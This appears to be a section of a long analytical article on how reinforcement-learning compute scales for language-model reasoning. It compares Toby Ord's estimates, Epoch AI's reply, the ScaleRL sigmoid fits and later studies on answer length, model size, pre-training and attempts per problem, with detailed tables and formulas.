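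If the explanation is right, the shallow slope is partly temporary. A developer cannot lengthen answers forever, and once they stop growing, doubling the compute will again double the number of steps. The reader also argued that developers had increased RL compute faster than the supply of training problems, because compute was cheap at first, and that better data would recover some of the loss. He guessed that to match a given increase in pre-training compute, RL compute would have to grow by that factor raised to the power 1.5 or 2, while Ord's figures imply a power of 3. Matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute by his guess, and a million times as much by Ord's figures.

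### Holding answers short

A developer could limit answer length during training to keep the compute per step from rising, but the lost performance may outweigh the savings. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) compares several ways of training a small model on mathematics. Its own method, Delethink, lets the model think for 24,000 tokens in chunks of 8,000. Each step took less compute than in ordinary RL with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and the model scored at least as well after the same number of steps. Ordinary RL with a limit of 8,000 tokens ended 5.5% behind Delethink. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the compute needed for long answers without shortening them.

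*Budget Internalization* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on length. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues trained three small models with strict limits on answer length, then tested each at many lengths. One was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters and already wrote long chains of reasoning. They trained it on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens and gave no reward for an unfinished answer.

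The trained model beat the original by 34.8 points on AIME with a limit of 4,000 tokens at test time, but trailed it by 30.2 points with a limit of 64,000. At the higher limit, the original averaged 27,300 tokens per answer, while the trained model averaged about 5,000. The same training run can therefore show a large gain or a large loss from RL compute, depending only on the token limit at test time.

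The gain at 4,000 tokens shows that RL can raise a score a great deal without longer answers, though Ord's decomposition might suggest otherwise. Some of the gain came from the original model reaching the token limit before it finished, as it did on every AIME problem. But when Zavidnyi and colleagues cut the original model off and made it answer, its score rose by only 8.9 points, so the limit doesn't explain the remaining gain of about 26 points.

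They also tested coding, on LiveCodeBench v6, though none of the training was on code. A version of Qwen trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens came within 1 point of the original when both had 64,000 tokens, and its average answer was 8,300 tokens long against the original's 38,300. The version trained with a limit of 4,000 fell 9 points short. For the first of these models, RL bought nearly the same coding score for about a fifth of the tokens, an improvement that a curve of pass rate against training compute would miss entirely. (The original still ran out of room on 45% of the coding problems, so its lead might grow with a higher limit.)

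RL can therefore make a model's answers longer or shorter, depending on the model's initial behavior and on what the training rewards. Ord's essays describe what happened when developers let answers grow, as most leading developers did.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* responded to Ord. It agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL when a model can already solve a task with more inference. It disagrees about how poor the returns to RL are and how long the extra cost of inference will last.

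Epoch AI objects that Ord estimated the returns from slopes based on a handful of points, on charts without numbers on the compute axis. This is a fair complaint about the precision of the 10,000 figure. The complaint about missing numbers is weaker, because Ord's November revision had already included a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. Epoch AI adds that such trends often depend on training details that outsiders don't have.

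Epoch AI also expects RL to have become more efficient since o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost and OpenAI had little reason to economise. It cites a study by Khatri and colleagues in which performance rises more than twice as steeply with an improved recipe as with GRPO on a logarithmic compute axis. If RL gained 30 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15, Ord's exchange rate would become one to one, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take a hundredfold increase in RL compute. But Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI did for o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its original recipe had the faults of plain GRPO.

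The argument about cost has stronger support. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which draws partly on Epoch AI's data, finds the same range of 5 to 10 for frontier models and includes software engineering benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the real price decline may be slower.

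Falling prices reduce the cost of matching earlier scores, but they aren't evidence that RL itself yields more. Ord had allowed for them in the comments on his post, where he put efficiency gains at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of three. At that rate, efficiency gains would take six years to offset the cost of a thousandfold increase in inference. At Epoch AI's rate, they would take between three years and a little over four. Ord doubted that most consumers would pay much more per query in the meantime. He named coding as a possible exception, where some customers might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much for a somewhat better system, but he was sceptical even there.

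Epoch AI's remaining objection is that RL lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. It cites many of the tasks used by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. An exchange rate between RL and inference is meaningless for such a task, because the older model scores zero however long it thinks. A reader of Ord's post made a similar point by asking whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model if it had 100 times the inference. Ord replied that he also believes RL makes longer reasoning productive, but is concerned that developers must then pay for both the RL and the longer reasoning.

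This objection probably matters more for software than for the math tasks behind Ord's slopes. A model that has never learned to navigate a repository may fail however long its answer is, and one that has learned will still need many steps to finish the job. RL training would then have made the task possible, even though the long answer would still add to inference compute.

Ord gave his own forecast in *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, also in February 2026. He saw room for RL compute to grow about tenfold before it equalled pre-training compute, and for another tenfold increase after that. He expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 rather than in 2026, but said that research and engineering could improve the returns. He also warned that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost may keep rising simply because developers spend more on inference.

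## Why did later studies fit an S-shaped curve?

Ord based his exchange rate on straight lines. In October 2025, the same month as his essays, Khatri and colleagues published an S-shaped curve. They did most of the work at Meta and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their slides for that talk, they explain that the curve has this shape mainly because accuracy is bounded, which bounds the curve too.

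Later studies also fit an S-shaped curve for a practical reason. Long RL runs are expensive, and a recipe that leads early can finish behind. If developers can predict the rest of a run from its first part, they can compare recipes on short runs and pay for only one long one. That prediction requires estimating both how fast the score improves and where it levels off, and a straight line never levels off.

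### The formula

The curve is a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, written as a fraction, so 0.645 means 64.5%. The other symbols are:

- **R₀**, the pass rate at the start of RL. When C is tiny, C_mid/C is huge, the last term almost vanishes and R(C) stays close to R₀.
- **A**, the ceiling. When C is huge, C_mid/C is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1 and R(C) approaches A. The total gain on offer is A − R₀.
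- **C_mid**, the midpoint. When C equals C_mid, the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so the model has made half of the total gain.
- **B**, the steepness. A larger B packs the gain into fewer doublings of compute around the midpoint.

The table shows what the formula implies for two values of B from the study's fits, the first for its largest mathematics run and the second for its only coding curve.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of total gain, B = 1.7 | Added by the last doubling | Share of total gain, B = 1.09 | Added by the last doubling |
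|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 9% | | 18% | |
| ½ | 24% | 15% | 32% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 26% | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 76% | 26% | 68% | 18% |
| 4 | 91% | 15% | 82% | 14% |
| 8 | 97% | 6% | 91% | 9% |
| 16 | 99% | 2% | 95% | 5% |

On an S-shaped curve, each doubling of compute improves performance by more than the last until the midpoint, and by less after it. The doublings just before and just after the midpoint add equal amounts, so a short stretch of the curve can look like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

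Past the midpoint, it is easier to think about how far the model still has to go. Subtracting R(C) from A gives

A − R(C) = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C/C_mid)^B)

When C is much larger than C_mid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and

A − R(C) ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

The distance to the ceiling therefore shrinks in proportion to C^−B. With B = 1.7, doubling the compute leaves about 31% of that distance (2^−1.7), and a tenfold increase leaves about 2% (10^−1.7). A model 10 points below its ceiling would be 3.1 points below it after one doubling and 0.2 points below after a tenfold increase.

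The approximation is accurate only when compute is far above the midpoint. Doubling compute from C_mid reduces the distance from 50% of the total gain to 24%, so nearly half of the distance remains, compared with 31% under the approximation.

### The runs and the fit

Khatri and colleagues mainly used an 8-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning examples, counting repeats, and then applied RL on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. A standard training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. The model could generate about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the system inserted a phrase telling it to stop and answer.

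They spent the study's 400,000-plus GPU-hours in three stages:

- They compared individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Some recipes became unstable beyond that.
- They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.
- They tested ScaleRL with larger batches, longer answers, a larger model and a mixture of mathematics and code, in runs of 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

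With 16 attempts at each of the 1,000 held-out problems, sampling luck should move a score by less than half a percentage point. Differences between training runs cause more error. When the team trained ScaleRL three times with the same settings, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error.

The later studies generally leave about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. In most of the smaller runs, that is about 1,000 steps, or one pass through the training problems. The score rises quickly and almost linearly during this period, though with less stable recipes it often stalls or fluctuates. The cutoff was a compromise between excluding noisy early points and keeping enough points to fit the curve.

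For a run with a low midpoint, the cutoff removes much of the lower half of the S. The standard ScaleRL run has a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92, so according to the fitted curve, it had made more than a quarter of its gain before the fit began. Such a run therefore mostly shows how the score levels off. Whether the score also rose slowly at first matters much less to a developer deciding whether to keep training.

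Fitting A, B and C_mid all at once proved difficult, so the team used a grid search. They tried every ceiling A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 evenly spaced midpoints C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, and found the best B for each pair. They kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

This procedure always returns a ceiling between 45% and 80%, so it can estimate where a score will level off but not whether it will. The ceiling is an assumption, justified only if the fitted curve predicts scores that were not used in the fit.

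### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

The largest run was the main test of those predictions. Khatri and colleagues raised the batch to 2,048 attempts, fitted the curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and continued training to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. Scores after 50,000 GPU-hours followed the predicted curve closely.

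The estimate also held up when they changed which scores they used:

| Scores used in the fit, by GPU-hours | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.67 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | 1.56 |

Adding the second half of the run raised the ceiling by one percentage point, well inside the margin of two. (The margin itself comes from the three smaller runs. The team ran the 100,000 GPU-hour experiment once.)

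The match between forecast and result is weaker evidence for this exact formula than the doubling of compute suggests. By 50,000 GPU-hours, the run had used 4.6 times the compute at the curve's midpoint, and the fitted curve puts it at 93% of its total gain. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve puts it at 98%. The forecast therefore covered about 5% of the total gain, which is at most 3 percentage points even if the model had started from zero. A fairly wide range of curves would have come within 2 points of the right answer.

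It is good evidence that this run was flattening, though. On the fitted curve, doubling compute from 25,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours adds about 13% of the total gain, and doubling it again adds 5%. The measured scores matched this pattern. Returns were diminishing for this model, trained with this recipe on these problems, and the second 50,000 GPU-hours improved scores on the held-out problems very little.

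A run on Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, was a harder test. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its parameters work on each token. The team fitted the curve to the run's results up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000. The fitted values imply that scores would rise over that stretch by about 8% of the total gain, or up to 6 percentage points, and the measured scores again followed the curve.

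### The one run with code

In the study's only run with code, Khatri and colleagues used ScaleRL to train a model on mathematics and programming together, and tracked a separate validation score for each.

The programming problems came from the DeepCoder dataset, which has about 24,000 problems paired with tests, according to Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, the page for a coding model trained on it. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* lists the sources as SYNTHETIC-1 (about 16,000 problems), TACO Verified (7,500) and LiveCodeBench (600). Each problem needed a verified solution and at least five tests. Five tests can miss a bug, so the pass rate on problems like these may include some faulty programs.

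The study reports the fitted parameters for both subjects:

| Curve | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Steepness (B) | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, joint run | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |
| Mathematics, joint run | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics, mathematics-only run | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |

The ceilings for code and mathematics are close, but they are for different sets of problems, so we can't tell from them which subject is nearer its limit. The two mathematics ceilings, with and without code, are within the margin of error of each other, which suggests that adding code did little harm to performance in mathematics.

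Code differs from mathematics in the same run in that its curve is less steep. Far above the midpoint, doubling the compute leaves 47% of the previous distance to the ceiling for code and 24% for mathematics. A tenfold increase leaves 8% for code and about 1% for mathematics. The next table shows the fitted values converted into shares of each subject's total gain.

| Total GPU-hours | Code | Mathematics |
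|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 66% |
| 8,000 | 85% | 89% |
| 16,000 | 92% | 97% |
| 32,000 | 96% | 99% |

The coding score rises faster at first than the mathematics score but approaches its ceiling more slowly. The mathematics score reaches 95% of its total gain after about 12,000 GPU-hours, and the coding score after about 25,000. If the fit is right, the coding score had a larger share of its total gain left late in the run than the mathematics score did.

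The two trends have very different steepness values, 2.05 and 1.09, although Khatri and colleagues describe them as clean and parallel, and they may look that way on a plot. Elsewhere in the study, they treat a smaller gap, between 2.01 and 1.77, as a real difference in efficiency between two loss functions. They also say that the error margin on B is hard to estimate, and a single joint run can't show how much the coding value would change in a repeat.

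A wide spread of problem difficulty could produce such a gradual curve. If the model learns to solve some programming problems almost immediately and others only after long training, its average score rises early and keeps rising slowly late in training. The DeepCoder problems do come from three quite different collections, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

The compute in these figures also covers the whole run, including attempts at mathematics problems. Training only on code might reach the same coding score with fewer GPU-hours, or might need more if the mathematics training was helping. The midpoint of 1,675 GPU-hours therefore does not show how much compute a code-only run would need to achieve half the coding gain.

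How far the team extrapolated the coding curve is less clear than for the largest mathematics run. They say that in this part of the study they fitted the curve to the first half of the planned compute and then trained through the second half, which would make the extrapolation a single doubling. They put their larger runs at 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours but give no separate total for the joint run. At any total in that range, the fitted coding curve rises by less than 3 percentage points over the second half. The scores from the extended training stayed in line with the curve, which is encouraging, but the test was about as easy as the one at 100,000 GPU-hours.

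The cutoff also matters more for code. By the usual cutoff of 1,500 GPU-hours, the coding score had already made about 47% of its gain. If the fit began there, nearly the whole lower half of this S-curve would be extrapolated backwards from later data.

The team also tested the joint run on LiveCodeBench problems from January to June 2025, which differ somewhat from the training data. They plot those scores against compute but report fitted parameters only for the validation curves. They call the multi-task results preliminary and suggest that others study how the task mixture affects predictability.

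Even so, this evidence combines a coding score, an amount of compute in GPU-hours and a single base model, which the developers' announcements do not. The published figures for DeepCoder also include compute, but only two scores. Agentica reports that RL raised the model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 53% to 60.6%, and The Decoder reports that training took two and a half weeks on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 13,000 GPU-hours. Scores from only the start and end of training cannot show whether the second half of that compute raised pass@1 as much as the first.

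### A fixed model, fixed problems and familiar tests

Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Under those conditions, more compute changes C but not the ceiling, A, so extra training can't lift a recipe above its ceiling. A developer who changes the recipe, the model or the problems gets a new curve with a new ceiling. The ceiling of 0.615 for code applies only to one such combination and doesn't measure how well language models can learn to program.

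The data condition is stricter than it sounds, because in these experiments more compute meant more passes over the same problems. The largest run made about 15 million attempts, over 7,400 steps of 2,048 attempts each. At 16 attempts per problem, that is roughly 18 passes through the 52,000 training problems, and more through the harder ones, since the recipe drops problems that the model has nearly mastered. Some of the flattening may come from running out of new problems to learn from. The study did not include a run with a growing supply of problems, which would separate this cause from others.

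As is normal in studies of pre-training, the study took its validation problems from the same source as its training problems, which leaves open how well the gains carry over to other work. It reports that validation scores and outside benchmarks generally move together. But in its runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising, so a developer watching only the validation curve would have missed the plateau.

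The forecasts also work only for recipes that stay stable. The team's version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit. A sigmoid whose ceiling is above its starting score can level off but never fall, so a fit to the stable part of that run would not have predicted the problem.

Every coding problem in the joint run requires a program that the system can check with tests. The team leaves multi-turn training, including agentic tasks, to future research.

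Later papers have reused the formula with varying success. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a 2026 study of theorem proving, applies it to a different score, the share of training problems that the model has solved at least once so far. This share can never fall. The study measures compute by the number of attempts. The fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers removed up to 30% of the data from the end of training or dropped half the points at random. They still treat the ceiling as an additional measure rather than a substitute for long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

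Fitting the formula also requires a long enough run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) had enough data to determine the full sigmoid only for its runs on a tiny model of 20 million parameters, and used a log-linear approximation for the rest. Cheng and colleagues obtained close fits with both shapes, explaining on average more than 99% of the variation in the scores they fitted, and attributed their less reliable coding forecasts to training noise. A close fit to the early part of a coding run therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the rest.

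### What the curves are good for

In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), published a few days after the study, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, calls the study "the first definitive paper on scaling RL" and a must-read. He is more reserved about what its curves show.

Lambert contrasts these RL curves with the scaling laws for pre-training, which relate a model's error at predicting text to the compute spent. Developers use those laws to choose a model's size and shape before a run that is too expensive to test even in part. The RL curves track accuracy on a set of training-like problems, which is a much more bounded measure, and he thinks they mainly help a developer decide which algorithm to leave running. For now, he regards them as a way to get the most out of a given base model. He adds that the pre-training laws might have looked equally narrow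 at first.

He also describes the usual shape of an RL run as a quick rise and a slow saturation, with about 80% of the gain in accuracy often arriving in the first few steps. What the forecast then covers is the last few percentage points, which may take ten or a hundred times as many samples. That fits the arithmetic of the largest run, where the second half of the compute was worth at most 3 points. (He says that the fits used a quarter of the compute to predict the rest. For the largest run, it was half.)

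Lambert's main complaint is that the study doesn't compare training datasets or show how to choose a base model that gives the best result for the combined cost of pre-training and RL. He reports that his own group finds an 8-billion-parameter model can solve most Polaris-type problems after simple fine-tuning on worked reasoning, so stronger base models may need harder problems than open datasets contain. In Interconnects, he calls for a study that reproduces the curves on different kinds of data. Such a study matters even more for coding than for mathematics, because the only published coding curve in the original study comes from one dataset and one run.

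## What raises or lowers the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues also fitted curves to many runs that used the same mathematics problems but changed the recipe or the model. Some changes moved the ceiling A, while others mainly changed how fast the score approached it.

### Repairs to a weak recipe

The largest reported gain from a single fix came from more precise arithmetic. The GPUs that generate attempts run different software from those that update the model, and rounding makes the two groups assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Khatri and colleagues adopted a fix from the Chinese developer MiniMax, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision on both groups, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

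Such small errors matter because the update uses a ratio for each token:

ρ = probability on the updating GPUs / probability on the generating GPUs

The ratio is meant to correct for changes in the model since it generated the attempt, but rounding errors also affect it. The DAPO loss function ignores a token from a successful attempt once ρ exceeds a limit, which was 1.26 in the team's version. If a rare token has a probability of 0.010 on the generating GPUs and 0.013 on the updating ones, ρ is 1.3 and the model learns nothing from that token, even if rounding caused the whole difference.

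The loss function also affected the ceiling. CISPO, another MiniMax method, caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update, while GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer. Both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. The team chose CISPO because changing its cap from 4 to 8 made no significant difference, whereas DAPO's ceiling depended on its limit and some GSPO runs collapsed partway through.

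Updating only on groups that provided a learning signal also raised the ceiling, as did permanently dropping problems the model had nearly mastered.

These comparisons came from the study's short runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, though the precision fix kept training stable to about 6,000. The fits normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the 0.52 is an extrapolation from a short stretch of training with an unstable recipe. The error margin of 0.02 comes from repeats of the stable final recipe and may be too small for the unstable one. The nine-point gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

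### Why no single repair seems essential

Undoing ScaleRL's choices one at a time left the ceilings within the error margin. Even going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

Most of the remaining differences were in efficiency. The steepness B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. Far above the midpoint, doubling compute leaves 25% of the distance to the ceiling with CISPO and 29% with DAPO. To compare steepness, the team gave every version the same average ceiling and fitted B again, which is why ScaleRL has a B of 2.01 here and 1.92 when its ceiling is fitted freely. With the ceiling fixed this way, any small difference in the true ceilings would show up as a difference in B.

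So adding a change to a weak recipe can raise the ceiling a lot, while removing the same change from a strong one hardly lowers it. This is probably because higher precision and CISPO address the same problem. Higher precision reduces the rounding errors that push tokens past DAPO's limit, and CISPO keeps those tokens in the update anyway. The weak recipe had neither, so adding either one helped. When the team removed one from ScaleRL, the other was still there. The team doesn't report a ScaleRL run with both removed, which would test this explanation.

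Khatri and colleagues advise against dropping fixes that look redundant, because they may matter elsewhere. On Scout, the larger Llama 4 model, ScaleRL did better with the precision fix than without it.

In ScaleRL, the GPUs that generate answers receive each new version of the model immediately, even in the middle of an answer. The paper is inconsistent about whether this raises the ceiling. Its main comparison found that immediate updates raised efficiency and left the ceiling about the same, but according to an appendix, they raise the ceiling too.

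The removal tests don't show how many ceiling-raising changes remain undiscovered, but they suggest that repairs of this kind run out. Several versions of the recipe ended up near 0.61, and once training can tolerate rounding errors, a second fix for them adds little. Another nine-point gain from adjusting the loss function or the arithmetic therefore looks unlikely for this model and these problems. But the team didn't compare different sets of mathematics problems, and it based rewards only on whether the final answer was right. It left more detailed rewards and methods of checking answers that take more compute to future work. If large improvements remain, they seem more likely to come from these untested areas.

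### Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model

With the recipe settled, the changes that still raised the ceiling were ones that also made each step more expensive.

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Steepness (B) | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 attempts per batch, 14,000-token answers | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 attempts per batch | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
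| 2,048 attempts per batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 32,000-token answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

The difference in results between batches of 512 and 768 is too small to be meaningful. The larger batch and the longer answers each added 3.5 points, more than the margin of 2, though each result comes from a single run. No reported run combined the two, so we don't know whether the gains would be additive.

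Longer answers slow early training considerably. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 97% of its total gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers has made 66%. If both runs started at a pass rate of 40%, the run with longer answers would take the lead after about 28,000 GPU-hours. If both started at zero, it would take the lead after about 50,000. A developer who compared the two settings at 16,000 GPU-hours would pick the standard one, which has the lower ceiling.

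Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It fell almost identically per step with batches of 768 and 2,048, so the larger batch didn't help by keeping the model's answers more varied.

Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one sixth of that model's RL compute, which would be about 16,700 GPU-hours measured against the 100,000 GPU-hour run. This large saving doesn't account for pre-training compute. Scout also has a different architecture from the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

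None of these comparisons used coding problems. The precision problem very likely affects coding too, because rounding errors don't depend on the subject, and a similar mismatch made Microsoft's training collapse in runs that included programming. Nobody has measured how much the ceiling for code would rise with longer answers or larger batches.

### Model size within one family

Tan, Geng and colleagues isolate the effect of model size better in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025, published at ACL 2026). They applied RL to the Qwen2.5 models, which share an architecture and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained 63 models on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeated each configuration three times, and tested on 500 held-out problems.

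They describe each model's failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, with a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

C is compute, N is the number of parameters and E sets the height of the line. The slope k(N) says how quickly failures fall, and it depends on model size:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

In one fit to the base models, k has a maximum, K_max, of 0.135 and reaches half of it at a model size, N₀, of 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what these values imply.

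| Parameters | Slope (k) | Fall in failure rate per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 3.2% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 4.7% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 6.4% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 8.9% |

The falls are relative, so a 32-billion-parameter model that fails on 50% of problems would fail on about 46.8% after one doubling. (Tan and colleagues count the compute for updating the model but not for sampling. That should shift each line sideways without changing its slope much.)

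Tan and colleagues use "saturation" to mean that k levels off as models grow. In their formula, a given model's failure rate keeps falling towards zero with more compute, so there is no ceiling below 100%. In an appendix, they fit an S-shaped alternative in which the failure rate levels off at a floor that is lower for larger models. Both formulas fit the data closely, so the evidence that larger models have higher ceilings is weaker than the evidence that they gain more from each doubling of compute.

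Final pass rates rose with model size. The base models reached 33.8% at 7 billion parameters, 54.0% at 32 billion and 60.7% at 72 billion. For the same compute, though, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one early in training, because each of its steps needs less compute and it can take more of them.

The ceiling depends on more than model size. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. However, the 70-billion-parameter version peaked at around 50% on the held-out problems, compared with roughly 59% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

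The study also tested the effect of repeating problems while keeping the total amount of practice fixed. Going through a smaller set of problems up to 25 times made no significant difference, but going through a set 100 times led to overfitting. The largest ScaleRL run went through its problems about 18 times, so repetition is somewhat less likely to explain why that run flattened. It could still be the cause, because ScaleRL trained for much longer in total.

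All of the training was on mathematics. The only coding test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and scores on it stayed almost flat at every model size. So whatever raises the ceiling in mathematics will probably raise coding scores only if the model trains on code.

### More pre-training

Models of different sizes also differ in how well they predict text before RL begins. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), by Jingyan Shen and colleagues, studies this difference directly, using chess because pre-training many language models is expensive. The researchers pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and applied RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. They ran RL at four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters,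 and at each size started from checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training.

For most of the runs, Shen and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on a single attempt, L_pt is the model's error at predicting human moves after pre-training, N is the model's size, T is the number of pre-training tokens, and C is RL compute. C_ref is a fixed amount of RL compute used for comparison. f gives R at C_ref, and g gives the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C.

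Models that had a lower prediction error after pre-training scored higher with the same amount of RL (a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in magnitude). Models pre-trained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL (a correlation of 0.84). In the 20-million-parameter runs, the only ones with a fitted ceiling, models with a lower prediction error also had a higher ceiling.

The best share of a fixed compute budget to spend on RL rose as the budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. Using their formula, Shen and colleagues found that the best share also rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. With little compute, starting RL early didn't make up for a weak base model.

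By contrast, RL barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, and additional pre-training often improved it more than RL did. This bears on the open dispute about whether RL adds abilities that the base model lacked.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. They did not test coding, but if the pattern holds there, a better base model will raise the curve of coding performance against RL compute and make it steeper, and the RL compute axis will not include the compute used for pre-training.

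### More attempts at each problem

A developer with a fixed model and a fixed budget still has to decide how to divide the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measure RL compute by the number of attempts:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems per batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With a total of a million attempts and 32 problems per batch, a developer could make about 3,900 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 61 updates with 512.

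The experiments, all on mathematics, used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The main ones trained one model separately on an easy set of problems, which it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a hard set, which it initially solved at most 6.25% of the time.

The best number of attempts per problem grew with the compute budget. Runs with few attempts improved quickly but levelled off early, while runs with many started slowly and ended higher. The best number stopped growing at 512 on the easy set, although the team tried up to 2,048, and at a smaller number on the hard set.

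Part of the reason is that more attempts are more likely to include a rare success. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 8% with 8 attempts (1 − 0.99⁸) and about 72% with 128. More attempts also give a more accurate group average, but that seems to matter little. When the team generated 256 attempts to calculate the average and trained on only 64 of them, the model did about as well as with 64 attempts in total.

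On the easy set, extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, while on the hard set they helped it solve more problems at least once. Very large groups of attempts did worse on the hard set, probably because they used compute on problems the model never solved and left fewer updates for those it was starting to learn.

The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts. On the easy set, scores varied by 1.9% across different numbers of problems and by 9.2% across different numbers of attempts. On the hard set, they varied by 2.2% and 3.1%. The test sets had only 300 problems with four attempts at each, so sampling luck could explain a good part of the hard-set differences.

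These results partly conflict with those of ScaleRL, in which Khatri and colleagues kept the batch at 768 attempts and varied the attempts per problem from 8 to 32. They judged the fitted curves essentially unchanged, with ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested a much wider range, which may be why they saw a clearer effect. In both studies, a larger total batch helped when there was enough compute to use it.

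### One run or the best available recipe

Cheng, Xie and colleagues also plotted a frontier showing the best score any of their settings reached at each level of compute. A run with 8 attempts per problem can stop improving while the frontier keeps rising, because at higher compute budgets the best score comes from a run with more attempts per problem. Someone who watched only the 8-attempt run would wrongly conclude that extra compute had stopped helping.

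The ScaleRL curves allow a similar comparison, assuming that the standard run and the run with longer answers both start at 30%. Between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for the standard run rises by less than 0.1 points, while the curve for longer answers rises by 1.4 points, from 62.6% to 64.0%. By then the standard run has almost nothing left to gain, but the same model can still improve on the same problems when it is allowed longer answers.

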